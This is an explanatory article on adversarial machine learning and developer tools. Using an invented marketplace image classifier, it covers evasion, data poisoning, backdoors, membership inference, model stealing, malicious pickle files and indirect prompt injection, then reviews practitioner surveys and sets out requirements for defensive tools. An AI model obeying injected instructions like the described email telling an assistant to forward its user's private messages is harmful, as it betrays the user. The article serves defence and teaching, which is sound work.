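# Tools that help machine-learning developers find and reason about attacks on their models

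## Attacks on models and the tools that address them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model learns or decides, and of defences against them. A training procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Someone who can tamper with the examples, or probe the trained model with chosen inputs, may be able to manipulate its outputs, copy it or learn about its training data, even if the surrounding software has no bugs. Developers can look for these weaknesses in their own systems with tools that range from catalogues of known attacks to programs that carry them out.

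An invented example with ordinary parts helps to tell the attacks apart. An online marketplace lets anyone upload photos of goods for sale. An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, screens each photo and blocks banned goods such as weapons. The marketplace's developers downloaded a general image model from a public repository and fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on their own photos. Outside programs can query the classifier through an API, which returns a category and a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to that category. Users can report photos that the classifier misjudged, and the developers retrain the model on these reports once a month.

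### Seven attacks

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers often demonstrate evasion with computed changes too small for a person to notice, but simple, visible changes can also work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. A marketplace seller who crops a photo of a knife until only the handle shows is using much the same method.

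Poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, and routine performance monitoring usually catches it. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on only a few chosen inputs. In all the documented real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list (Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter, the malware-checking service VirusTotal), the attackers sent their samples after the system was released and relied on it to keep learning from what it received. Monthly retraining exposes the marketplace to the same kind of attack. The marketplace may be even more exposed, since a user report supplies a label along with the picture.

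A backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes a model give an output chosen by the attacker. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it assigned any later image with the patch to the same class. An ordinary test set contains no patched images, so accuracy on it can look normal. Vassilev and colleagues also cite backdoors that survive when a developer fine-tunes the last few layers of a model on clean data, so developers who start from a downloaded model can inherit its backdoor.

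Membership inference attacks use a model's outputs to infer whether a given record was in its training data. If the data comes from a medical study of a rare disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. One widely used method relies on the loss, the error that training minimizes. It tends to be lower on records the model was trained on. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct category. Suppose the marketplace's API gives one photo a *p* of 0.99 and another a *p* of 0.60. The losses are about 0.01 and 0.51, so an attacker using a threshold of 0.1 guesses that only the first photo was in the training set. The guess can be wrong because some photos are easy to classify even if the model wasn't trained on them.

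Model stealing, which many papers call model extraction, means copying a model's function by querying it and training another model on the outputs. The copy can be useful even if its weights differ from the original's. A competitor can save the cost of collecting and labelling data, and an attacker can study the copy at leisure and use it to develop evasion attacks against the original.

A malicious model file carries code that runs when a developer loads it. Python's pickle format, a popular way to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a file that begins with a command to delete everything on the developer's computer. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle models in about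 45% of the more heavily downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public host of pre-trained models.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and outside data through the same channel. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in a web page, document or email that the model reads on someone else's behalf. For example, an email might contain instructions for an assistant to forward its user's private messages to a stranger.

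| Attack | Where it enters | Where its effect appears | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment, through an input | Deployment, in the output for that input | A seller alters a photo of a banned item until it passes |
| Poisoning | Data collection | Deployment, after the next training run | Accounts file false reports before the monthly retraining |
| Backdoor | Data collection or training, possibly at an outside supplier; the trigger arrives at deployment | Deployment, only on inputs with the trigger | The downloaded base model lets through any photo with a certain sticker |
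| Membership inference | Deployment, through queries | Outside the model's behaviour: someone learns what the training data held | An API user checks whether a person's photo was in the training set |
| Model stealing | Deployment, through queries | Outside the system, in the attacker's copy | A competitor trains its own filter on the API's answers |
| Malicious model file | Before training, through a download | On the machine that loads the file | The base model's file steals passwords from the training server |
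| Prompt injection | Deployment, through typed text or a document | Deployment, in the model's text or actions | None, unless the team adds a language model |

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) contains a similar map, with an arrow for each attack from the step the attacker controls to the step it affects. The arrow for evasion starts and ends at deployment, but most of the others cross from one stage to another or leave the system altogether. Companies also tend to divide the work by stage.

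In a poisoning attack on the marketplace, false reports arrive during the month, and the staff who handle reports see a busy month. The machine-learning engineers then retrain the model, which fits its data as well as ever. Some weeks later, the moderators notice banned goods getting through in photos that nobody has altered. Each group sees only part of what happened, and no part looks much like an attack. Bieringer and colleagues argue that members of a data-science team form separate mental pictures of a shared workflow, which would make it harder to connect these observations. With generative models, the observations can be split between companies because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application.

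### What an attacker can see and change

Which of these attacks are realistic depends on the attacker's access, which can range from querying a public API to seeing or changing the model's weights or training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read answers. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), the weights and the training data. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere between these two.

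The amount of detail in a model's output matters a good deal, even to a black-box attacker. A seller who sees only the category learns whether each photo passed. A confidence score also shows whether a small change brought the photo closer to passing, and a search algorithm can use that to guide further changes. Recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Hiding the scores would make the marketplace's classifier harder to evade, but other attacks need only the category.

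An attacker may also be able to guess how the marketplace's model was built. *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It notes that companies often train open-source architectures on their own data, and that an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic stand-in for the model. An attacker who guesses which base model the marketplace used can download it too. Evasion attacks prepared on one model often work on another, so the attacker can do most of the work offline, without sending queries that the marketplace might log.

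An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their ability to change it. A user who files false reports changes the training data without knowing anything about the model, and a researcher who can read the weights may have no way to alter them. Attackers also differ in their access to hardware. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models, ranks attackers on four levels: remote use of the software, privileged control of it (such as an administrator's), the ability to read hardware measurements, and physical possession of the machine. Physical possession is unlikely when the classifier runs on the marketplace's own servers, but if the team shipped it inside a phone app, every user would possess a machine that runs it.

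### Where conventional security stops

Conventional security protects the accounts, keys, networks and code of any software. Stealing an API key from the marketplace is a conventional attack. But an attacker can also copy the model without breaking into anything, by signing up for a key, sending fifty thousand photos and training a copy on the answers. A firewall or password policy would not prevent this.

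A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to some lines of code and patch them, but a classifier's weakness to evasion lies in what it has learned, so there is no faulty line to correct. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which is based on an examination of deployed systems with millions of users, reports that even basic measures such as rejecting invalid inputs and patching are problematic with machine learning. The defender often cannot tell whether a strange input is an attack or merely something new. Vassilev and colleagues say that the widely used learning algorithms have no proofs of the sort that support much of cryptography, and that many defences are in use because they appear to work.

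The two fields still depend on each other. If the marketplace leaves its weights in an unprotected storage folder, a conventional security lapse gives an attacker white-box access. Banerjee and colleagues describe a longer possible chain in which an injected prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated memory access that flips bits in the stored weights, and the model begins to misclassify objects. Malicious model files are hard to assign to either field. The payload is ordinary malware that would run whatever the model's weights were, but it reaches developers through the practice, peculiar to machine learning, of downloading other people's models.

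### Mental models, threat models and five kinds of tool

A mental model is the incomplete picture a person has of how a system works, which they use to infer what can go wrong. A marketplace developer who pictures the classifier as something that takes in photos will probably think of attacks that use doctored photos, but may never think of attacks through the report button. Bieringer and colleagues judged that most of the 15 practitioners they interviewed did not understand machine-learning systems well enough to secure them.

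A threat model is a written description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do to a given system, which a team can then debate. For Evtimov and colleagues, drawing one up means asking who might want to abuse the system, with what capabilities, by what route and at what overall risk. One entry for the marketplace might describe a seller of banned knives who wants the listings to stay up, sees the confidence scores, can upload any photo and file reports from several accounts, and cannot see the weights. This seller might try evasion or poisoning. The entry gives little reason to worry about membership inference, which would need an attacker with a different aim.

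Tools for developers come in five kinds. Threat-modelling aids help developers work out which attacks could reach their system. One such aid is *ATLAS*, whose July 2026 version sorts attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, or aims, from reconnaissance to impact. It also labels techniques by whether attackers have used them or they are only demonstrated or feasible. MITRE (2026) also describes early work on code that reproduces some of the catalogued attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

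Attack libraries have a narrower use. They run known attacks against the developer's own model and measure how well those attacks work. Some are specialised, such as TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter, which both include membership inference.

A scanner checks a file or an application for signs of a known problem. Scanners for model files typically compare the functions a file would call with a list of forbidden ones. Kellas and colleagues got two backdoored models past two such scanners. One model called functions missing from the lists, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly.

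Explanatory displays are meant to show developers why an attack works and what it would look like in practice. A display might show a marketplace photo beside an altered copy and let the developer watch the confidence score fall as the alteration grows. Because its purpose is to change the developer's mental model, a display can succeed without making any classifier safer.

Teams can also use packaged defences instead of inventing their own. These include adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data, and loaders that refuse to run unapproved functions from a model file. Another is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation reveals. It limits membership inference by definition, but usually reduces accuracy. It gives no guarantee against model stealing, because it protects the training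 data rather than the model.

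## What developers misunderstand about attacks

Researchers have asked practitioners about these attacks in a few surveys and interview studies. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) ran an early survey of security and privacy awareness in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Bieringer and colleagues then tried to capture practitioners' mental models by having them draw their systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) followed up with a larger questionnaire in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked why so few companies defend their models in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. The newest of the five studies is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), though its academic participants are students.

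| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Boenisch and colleagues | Machine-learning practitioners; later papers disagree on whether there were 72 or 83 | Online survey |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees, some of them colleagues | Interviews of about 40 minutes, with drawing |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries | Anonymous online questionnaire |
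| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists and engineers, nearly all from the freelancing site Upwork | Interviews of about 80 minutes |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals in security or machine learning, and 15 students | Online survey; for the students, two hacking exercises with questionnaires |

### Attacks that need no break-in

In the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, each participant described a current project, sketched its pipeline (the steps from collecting data to running the model) on a shared digital whiteboard, and marked where threats might arise. The interviewers then described evasion, poisoning and membership inference and asked whether each one applied. That order let them see which threats participants thought of without help.

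Participants repeatedly confused attacks on models with break-ins to computer systems. One said that an evasion attacker would have to know which keys the company used. Another thought that only someone who had logged in to the company's computer could perform membership inference. A third said that a poisoning attack would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although poisoned data can arrive in users' uploads.

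The interviewers' wording caused one of the mix-ups. Their description of poisoning mentioned backdoors, and one participant took the word in its conventional sense, as hidden access built into software. This participant said the only way to get a backdoor into the company's models would be through a malicious Python module, and the drawing has "backdoor" pointing at the Python modules. Malicious modules are a real danger, but a model can also learn a backdoor from its training images.

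Bieringer and colleagues checked which threats came up in the same interview. Theft of code and theft of the model nearly always came up together. A data breach came up in eleven interviews and membership inference in three, but only two interviews included both. Most participants who worried about losing data apparently did not think of the model as a way for it to leak. A data scientist interviewed by Mink and colleagues held that view explicitly, saying that the data must not leak but that there was nothing specific to models to worry about.

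Mink and colleagues also interviewed a data engineer at a contracting company who considered adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, a concern in principle. The engineer said that an attacker could use them only after getting deep into the company's backend servers and modifying its data, and that anyone who got that far would cause bigger problems anyway. But the company offered its models to outsiders through an API, so an attacker could submit altered inputs without getting into the backend.

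An attacker can evade a model through its API using only ordinary queries. Suppose the marketplace blocks any photo with a weapon score above 0.5, and a seller's photo of a knife scores 0.94. The seller crops out most of the blade and gets 0.81. A darker background raises the score to 0.83, so the seller goes back to the lighter one, tilts the knife and gets 0.46, and the listing goes up. The seller has changed nothing on the marketplace's servers, and the logs contain four uploads from a registered user.

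The engineer spoke of someone who could "modify our data", which sounds more like poisoning than evasion. An attacker does need some kind of access to alter stored training records. But a team that applies the same reasoning to evasion will put its effort in the wrong place. Stronger backend security would not have stopped the seller, and a team that believes attackers need backend access has no reason to limit queries or hide confidence scores. Mink and colleagues did not attack the engineer's system, so nobody knows how well its models would have held up, but the belief about access is mistaken either way.

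A data scientist and manager in banking made a related error. The bank's clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, and this person expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. But the security team lets paying clients in. A dishonest client could, while appearing to be an ordinary customer, query the model as often as the contract allows and try to infer what was in the training data.

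The same confusion appears in Grosse and colleagues' larger questionnaire, which gave respondents a two-sentence description of each attack and asked why it was or wasn't relevant to them. Of the 49 people who explained why evasion mattered little, one listed multifactor login, role-based access, logging and encryption as protection, and five gave answers about training data, which an evasion attacker never touches. A short, correct definition does not always correct a misconception. In Mink and colleagues' interviews, several participants formed misconceptions while the interviewers were explaining the attacks, and it took a detailed discussion to clear them up.

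### Whole workflows and single models

Many of the practitioners described their models as parts of larger systems. In this respect they had a better picture than much of the research, since academic papers usually attack or defend one model on its own. Of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed, 11 presented their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several pipelines within it, and five placed the classifier inside a larger product. One described a chain of models, each working on the output of the one before.

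This wide view helps developers reason about attacks that cross from one step to another. A marketplace developer who draws the report button, the monthly retraining and the live classifier has drawn the whole route of a poisoning attack. Some participants could trace such routes. One drew a data injection attack as three arrows through successive parts of the pipeline, which the researchers had not expected.

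Others had the overview but could not describe a specific threat. When asked to specify one, a participant from a cybersecurity company said threats were everywhere, internal and external. Another said the countermeasures were all in the API but had to check the documentation to say what they were. Bieringer and colleagues suspect that the high-level view itself made threats harder for some people to assess, but they could not test this because participants also differed in many other ways.

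### Who would bother?

Seven of the 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One at a medical company could not see what anyone would gain by fooling its model. Another worked on a product with a community feature where people upload images, much like the marketplace. This participant said that some users might try to get unsafe pictures past the system, but the company had not seen much of that yet, so poisoning was not really a concern.

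The fact that a company hasn't seen an attack is reassuring only if it would have noticed one. False labels in a training set, for example, don't trigger an alert unless someone has built a check for them. Still, developers who doubt that attacks are common may be right. One participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen many criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems or in the processes around them. The participant added that these criminals probably didn't know adversarial machine learning existed, and that nobody at the participant's workplace had yet seen a systematic, scientific approach.

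Grosse and colleagues tried to put a number on it. Of their 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system at their workplace. The researchers then read what those 24 had written about the incidents. Nine answers were empty or too vague to classify, six described data breaches with no clear link to a model, and four described conventional attacks, such as crypto-miners stealing computing time. Five remained:

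- Job seekers sent spam to find out how best to get past a hiring system.
- Two respondents reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and both doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
- Somebody had retrained a system so that it gave false outputs.
- Staff at a partner firm who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

That leaves three clear attacks among 139 respondents, or about 2%. The true figure could well be higher, since few companies look for attacks and respondents mentioned a few more incidents elsewhere in the questionnaire. One respondent had watched users test which comments set off a spam filter and then share the results with each other. The respondent reported this under membership inference, but it is a good description of how people prepare an evasion attack.

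The labellers who sabotaged the labels didn't need to break in or have any technical skill, and their motive was obvious once someone thought to ask about it. A team that imagines only outside hackers would not have listed them as possible attackers.

Scepticism is not always a misunderstanding, however. When Grosse and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for dismissing an attack, many were sensible statements about access. In fourteen answers, the reason was that outsiders could not get at the training data. People dismissed model stealing in seven answers because outsiders could not query the model, and membership inference in nine because the data was public or otherwise not sensitive. If those statements are true, the respondents correctly did a small piece of threat modelling. The researchers could not check, because they had only a sentence or two from each person. Neither of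 the first two reasons would apply to the marketplace, which has public uploads and an open API.

Respondents also tended to confuse attacks with accidents. Six of those who thought evasion relevant did not see it as a security matter, and one suggested it might be a case of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. An attack and an accident can look identical in a single photo, but an attacker can repeat the failure deliberately. If the marketplace's classifier misses one knife photo in a hundred by accident, about 1% of knife listings get through. A seller who finds one photo that gets through can reuse it for every listing.

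### What developers have heard of

Almost two thirds of the people Boenisch and colleagues surveyed rated security as important or very important, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). Yet 24% of the sample of 72 or 83, or about 17 to 20 people, had heard of none of the listed attacks, which included evasion and poisoning. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, and nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning. Some thought they did but were describing generative adversarial networks, a largely unrelated way of training image generators.

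Lack of general skill does not explain this. Participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study averaged 6.64 correct answers out of eight on a multiple-choice test of machine learning, where guessing would have produced about 2.7. On a separate form, most said they had at least heard of evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model stealing, but only one claimed to be familiar with any of these, which the form defined strictly as being able to write down the mathematics.

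Courses did not reliably help. The participant who thought that poisoning had to get through Google's cloud had completed lectures on adversarial machine learning. Another, who reported no security training, accurately described model stealing as sending in 100,000 images, collecting the results and building a model from them. In the larger sample of Grosse and colleagues, people who reported knowledge of these attacks were more concerned about them and worked at organisations with more protective measures. But their concern may have led them to read about the attacks, and the protective measures included general ones such as documentation and incident plans.

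Developers who don't mention attacks on their models in an interview can have quite different attitudes to them, and some may only need someone to raise the subject. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people, and a third of them did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers did. Once the topic came up, six of the 15 said they felt insecure about it, including three who had not mentioned it before. Many asked afterwards how to defend against particular attacks.

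Developers who have heard of attacks tend to think of one kind and overlook the others. Kakkad and colleagues asked the eight professionals in their survey who had worked with neural networks which of several statements could be true of any such network. Five said an attacker might poison the training data, two said an attacker might alter an input to force a wrong prediction, and one said an attacker might reverse-engineer the model. All three attacks are possible. Only four of the eight thought convolutional networks, the standard type for images, might have security problems, although seven had used them.

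The information developers do get includes little about defences. Three participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had encountered these attacks at university, but none could describe a concrete defence. Company training covered passwords and phishing. The rest learned from research papers, which one participant had to read three or four times, or by chance from podcasts and blogs, which focused on attacks and mostly left out defences.

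### What developers test and watch

Only one of the 21 practitioners tested models for weakness to these attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for them. They tested their models in other ways, often thoroughly. Mink and colleagues list the usual measures, among them precision (the share of flagged items that belong in the category) and recall (the share of items in the category that the model flags). All of these measure performance only on the test set. If the marketplace's test photos come from honest sellers, a recall of 98% on weapons does not measure how well the model catches photos that someone has edited to get through.

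Some teams came closer to simulating an attack. One data scientist invited colleagues to give a new model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. This may well reveal some weaknesses, but an attack program searches far more systematically than people testing by hand, who mostly tried odd formats, negative numbers or very long sentences.

Monitoring had similar limits. The contractor's data engineer compared current data with data from a month earlier, and others waited for clients to complain. Mink and colleagues judge that such methods could catch poisoning that visibly damages performance, or an attacker who sends many queries. A subtle evasion attack that needs only a few queries would probably go unnoticed. At the marketplace, the knife seller's four uploads would be too few to show up in any monthly average.

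Teams may also have protections that they don't recognise. Bieringer and colleagues heard about some kind of defence in 13 of their 15 interviews. All 13 included a conventional one such as passwords or encryption, and eight included a measure that could hinder an attack on the model, though the company had often adopted it for another reason. Three participants had people reviewing data or outputs without security in mind, and another fed inputs the model was unsure about back into the training data only to improve accuracy. The researchers counted anything that makes an attack harder as a defence, including retraining, which is generous because retraining can also let in poisoned data.

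A step is easy to remove when no one knows what it protects against. If the marketplace's staff check user reports by hand only to keep the labels tidy, a manager could drop the check to save money without anyone objecting on security grounds.

### Obstacles inside the company

Even a developer with a perfect mental model would run into some of the problems that Mink and colleagues describe. One data scientist trained on data from the client without doing much work on the data itself. A data engineer knew little about what the models would require. The manager in banking said that the security team had never worked on a project with the data scientists and that the two groups lived in different worlds. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a model's security. In companies that split the work like this, it may be harder to get the wide view of the workflow that the start-up employees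 had.

Participants repeatedly mentioned money and time. One engineer said that project deadlines were so short that nobody had the time or energy for defences. A data scientist at a defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. This data scientist was the only participant whose assigned work had called for protection against these attacks, and even those clients often didn't ask for it.

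Some defences also lower a model's accuracy, and in financial forecasting a less accurate model loses money directly. One analyst said that the security staff would have to adapt, not the modellers. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat could make the whole project collapse. Both positions can be reasonable, but a company needs some estimate of the threat to choose between them, and almost nobody had one.

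Only one of the 21 had ever put such a defence in place, so many of these obstacles are ones people expected to face. Practitioners who had tried and failed might name different ones.

### How far the samples reach

Interviews can show that a belief exists and why people hold it. A single contractor who thinks evasion needs backend access shows that a working engineer can believe this. Fifteen interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a belief is. Even if the start-up employees had been a random sample, seven doubters out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of about 25% to 70%. By the same kind of calculation, up to 13% of practitioners could monitor for attacks even though none of the 21 studied did.

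None of the samples was random. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinational companies, and both declined after internal risk assessments, so firms with large security departments are missing. Freelancers on Upwork may have less contact with colleagues who know about security than permanent staff do. The sample of Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, probably overstates awareness among practitioners at large. They recruited partly in an online community for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an attack library, and nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined, some because they felt they knew too little.

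Self-reported concern about an attack can merely reflect how alarming it sounds. As a check, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

The statistics can also go wrong when samples are very small. Kakkad and colleagues report that security education is associated with concern about attacks, based on Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables. The test should add up the probabilities of all tables at least as unlikely as the observed one, assuming that education makes no difference. The published figure, 0.035, is the probability of the observed table alone. The full sum is 57/792, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction of the difference also fits the claim poorly, since only one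 of the seven professionals with security education called security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without.

These studies cannot show whether developers' understanding has improved, because nobody has put the same questions to comparable people twice. The 2026 study recruited some of its professionals at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary developers today. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, from 2025, still describes awareness as generally low, but it relies partly on the 2021 survey. The older studies concentrated on attacks such as evasion and poisoning, so they don't show what developers believe about prompt injection.

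### Twelve gaps

The findings fall into twelve gaps in developers' understanding, each with a sign that might reveal it at the marketplace. The first five are wrong beliefs, and developers may keep them even after learning more facts unless someone addresses the belief itself.

1. An attacker has to break in first. Asked about evasion, a developer describes the login system.
2. Conventional security protects the model as well. The team lists its firewall as a defence against copying through the API.
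3. Only stored data can leak. Nobody asks what the confidence scores reveal about the training photos.
4. Nobody would attack this system, or the team would have noticed. An empty incident log counts as evidence, although nothing in it could have recorded an attack.
5. A failure under attack is an ordinary error. The cropped knife goes into a folder of misclassified photos, and no one looks at what else the account uploaded that day.

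The next four are missing information. A developer can lack it without believing anything false.

6. Developers have not heard of an attack, or know its name but not how it works. The list of threats contains doctored photos and nothing else.
7. Nobody has measured the model under attack. The team can state its accuracy on honest photos and has no figure for altered ones.
8. Nobody would see an attack in progress. The dashboard shows monthly averages, with no view of repeated near-identical uploads.
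9. Developers do not know which of their existing steps hinder attackers, or which tools and defences they could add. A cost cut removes the manual check on user reports.

The last three are organisational obstacles, and would remain if every developer understood the attacks.

10. The people who collect the data, train the model and guard the network do not tell each other what they know. The engineers retrain on reports without hearing that moderators had found a cluster of suspicious accounts.
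11. No client, manager or project plan asks for protection against these attacks. The task stays at the bottom of the list until the release date has passed.
12. A defence costs accuracy or money that the company would rather keep. The team tries adversarial training, sees more honest listings blocked, and switches it off without recording why.

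## What a tool must do to close those gaps

Organisations were asking for tools before any of those five studies appeared. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed the main machine-learning developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance, and the other three, all in government, gave no clear answer. The paper's introduction puts the number without tools at 25, apparently by including the three government organisations. The sample had no start-ups and leaned towards fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking, so the industry as a whole may have been even less prepared.

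All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine of checks that accompanies ordinary software from design to release. Microsoft developed it after the CodeRed worm of 2001 exploited a one-line error in its web server. The company stopped new development for two months and paired its programmers with security experts to fix known bugs. Reported vulnerabilities later fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, though the two systems differed in many other ways. Kumar and colleagues went through the routine and listed twelve parts for which machine learning had no adequate counterpart:

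- During development, teams lacked a shared catalogue of attacks, rules for secure coding, automatic analysis of code and models, logs of important events, and detection rules that security analysts could exchange.
- Before deployment, they lacked security tests that run with every release, red teaming (in which an independent group attacks the system by any means it can) and centres where outsiders can inspect a product.
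- Under attack, they lacked identifiers and severity scores for weaknesses, plans for responding, methods for reconstructing what happened, and ways to repair a model.

Some of these now exist. MITRE's *ATLAS* is a catalogue of the kind the paper proposed, and some attack libraries cover membership inference, as it also suggested. Repairing a model remains harder. When users poisoned Tay, Microsoft took the chatbot offline, but the marketplace can't run without its filter. A retrained model may also keep the old weakness, so the team would have to repeat the attack on it as well as check its accuracy.

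### From gaps to acceptance tests

A catalogue closes a gap only if developers end up knowing or doing something they didn't before. "Raises awareness" is too vague to check, so the tool needs an acceptance test that gives a particular person a task they can fail. If developers think evasion needs backend access, for example, the tool must state the least access each attack needs, and a new user must then be able to say whether the marketplace's public API is enough.

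| Gap | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has to break in first | State the least access that each attack needs | A new user says correctly that the marketplace's API is enough for evasion |
| Conventional security protects the model as well | Audit model attacks and conventional security together, and match each safeguard to the attacks it hinders | The user says that the firewall won't stop copying through the API but a query limit will slow it |
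| Only stored data can leak | Explain what each output could reveal | The user explains how confidence scores could show that a photo was in the training set |
| Nobody would attack, or the team would have noticed | Name people with a motive, and the traces each attack would leave | The user says whether the current logs could have revealed the knife seller's attack |
| A failure under attack is an ordinary error | Check whether a failure is repeatable, and show related activity | Among 20 misclassified photos, the user finds the five that one account uploaded to probe the filter |
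| Developers don't know an attack, or know only its name | Show a worked example of every attack that could reach the system | The user describes, step by step, a poisoning attack through the report button |
| Nobody has measured the model under attack | Fit the time and libraries that developers have | A developer new to the tool measures the classifier's accuracy under attack within a day, without help |
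| Nobody would see an attack in progress | Link similar queries and alert a named person | Colleagues stage an attack on a test copy, and the person on duty finds the account responsible |
| Developers don't know which steps or defences hinder attackers | List existing steps that help, and state what each defence does not cover | The user says what the marketplace would lose by dropping the manual check of reports, and which attacks adversarial training leaves open |
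| Teams don't share what they know | Represent the whole workflow, with an owner for each step | Before retraining, an engineer finds the moderator who knows about suspicious reports, and asks |
| Nobody asks for protection | Report results as decisions | A manager reads one page and can say what to decide, by when, and what happens otherwise |
| A defence costs accuracy or money | Show costs beside benefits, and record the choice | Six months later, a new colleague can find out why the team switched adversarial training off |

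These tests can mislead if the team runs them carelessly. A user who guesses whether the API is enough for an attack has an even chance of being right. Asking for reasons helps, as does including an attack for which the API isn't enough, such as planting a backdoor in the downloaded base model. Results from small groups are also weak evidence, because if only 55% of developers could pass a test, all five in a group of five would still pass about one time in twenty.

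The tool's makers can't stand in for its users either. Mindermann, Keck and Wagner (2018) compared encryption libraries for the programming language Rust. Before their experiment, they considered the library ring more usable than rust-crypto, but participants were more successful with rust-crypto.

### One audit for two kinds of security

Bieringer and colleagues concluded from their interviews that tools should either require separate audits for conventional security and machine-learning security or offer countermeasures that address both. Otherwise a developer who confuses the two could finish a conventional audit and believe it had covered the model. They left open whether companies should treat the two fields separately in practice.

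Separate audits are easier to hand to specialists, but a team can keep postponing the unfamiliar one. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that targeted phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Measures that address both conventional attacks and attacks on models may be easier to justify to someone with that view. At the marketplace, a limit on uploads per account would slow a seller probing the filter and also make the server harder to overload.

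Software libraries need both kinds of check. Many security analysts in the Microsoft interviews assumed that the algorithms in standard machine-learning libraries (Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch) had already passed tests against attacks. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between expectations and reality.

These libraries also have ordinary bugs. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) drew on 854 machine-learning code repositories and found that the most frequent flaws were common ones such as buffer overflows and poor input checking. TensorFlow was among the repositories where vulnerabilities were most prominent, but people look harder for bugs in popular software, so this doesn't mean it is less secure than its rivals.

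### The whole workflow, at several levels of detail

Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, though these counts are approximate because the published answers add up to 29 for 28 organisations. A tool that only alters inputs to a finished classifier would miss poisoning, the most common concern. To find a poisoning route, the tool has to represent how data gets from the report button to the next training run.

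Bieringer and colleagues say that everyone who works on a product must be able to identify possible attacks and suitable defences, and they want standards to offer information at several levels of abstraction. A tool could offer these levels in a diagram whose arrows open to show more detail. A marketplace manager would see an arrow from user reports to retraining, and an engineer could open it to see who can file reports, how many each account may file and who checks them. Without that detail, developers may be like the interviewees who had a good overview but couldn't describe a specific threat.

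The diagram should also include logs. Kumar and colleagues propose that developers carry out the attacks that would harm their organisation and make sure they can trace the recorded events back to each attack. If the marketplace's team repeats the knife seller's four uploads and finds only daily totals in the logs, it knows to add a record of each upload.

### Little time and familiar libraries

Mink and colleagues heard from one practitioner who would search for Python packages with protection built in, and from another who would start with the functions of Google Cloud, where that participant already deployed models. None of the 21 participants knew of a tool for protecting models, although several existed. Research papers were a poor substitute, since one participant found that their results were never straightforward to reproduce.

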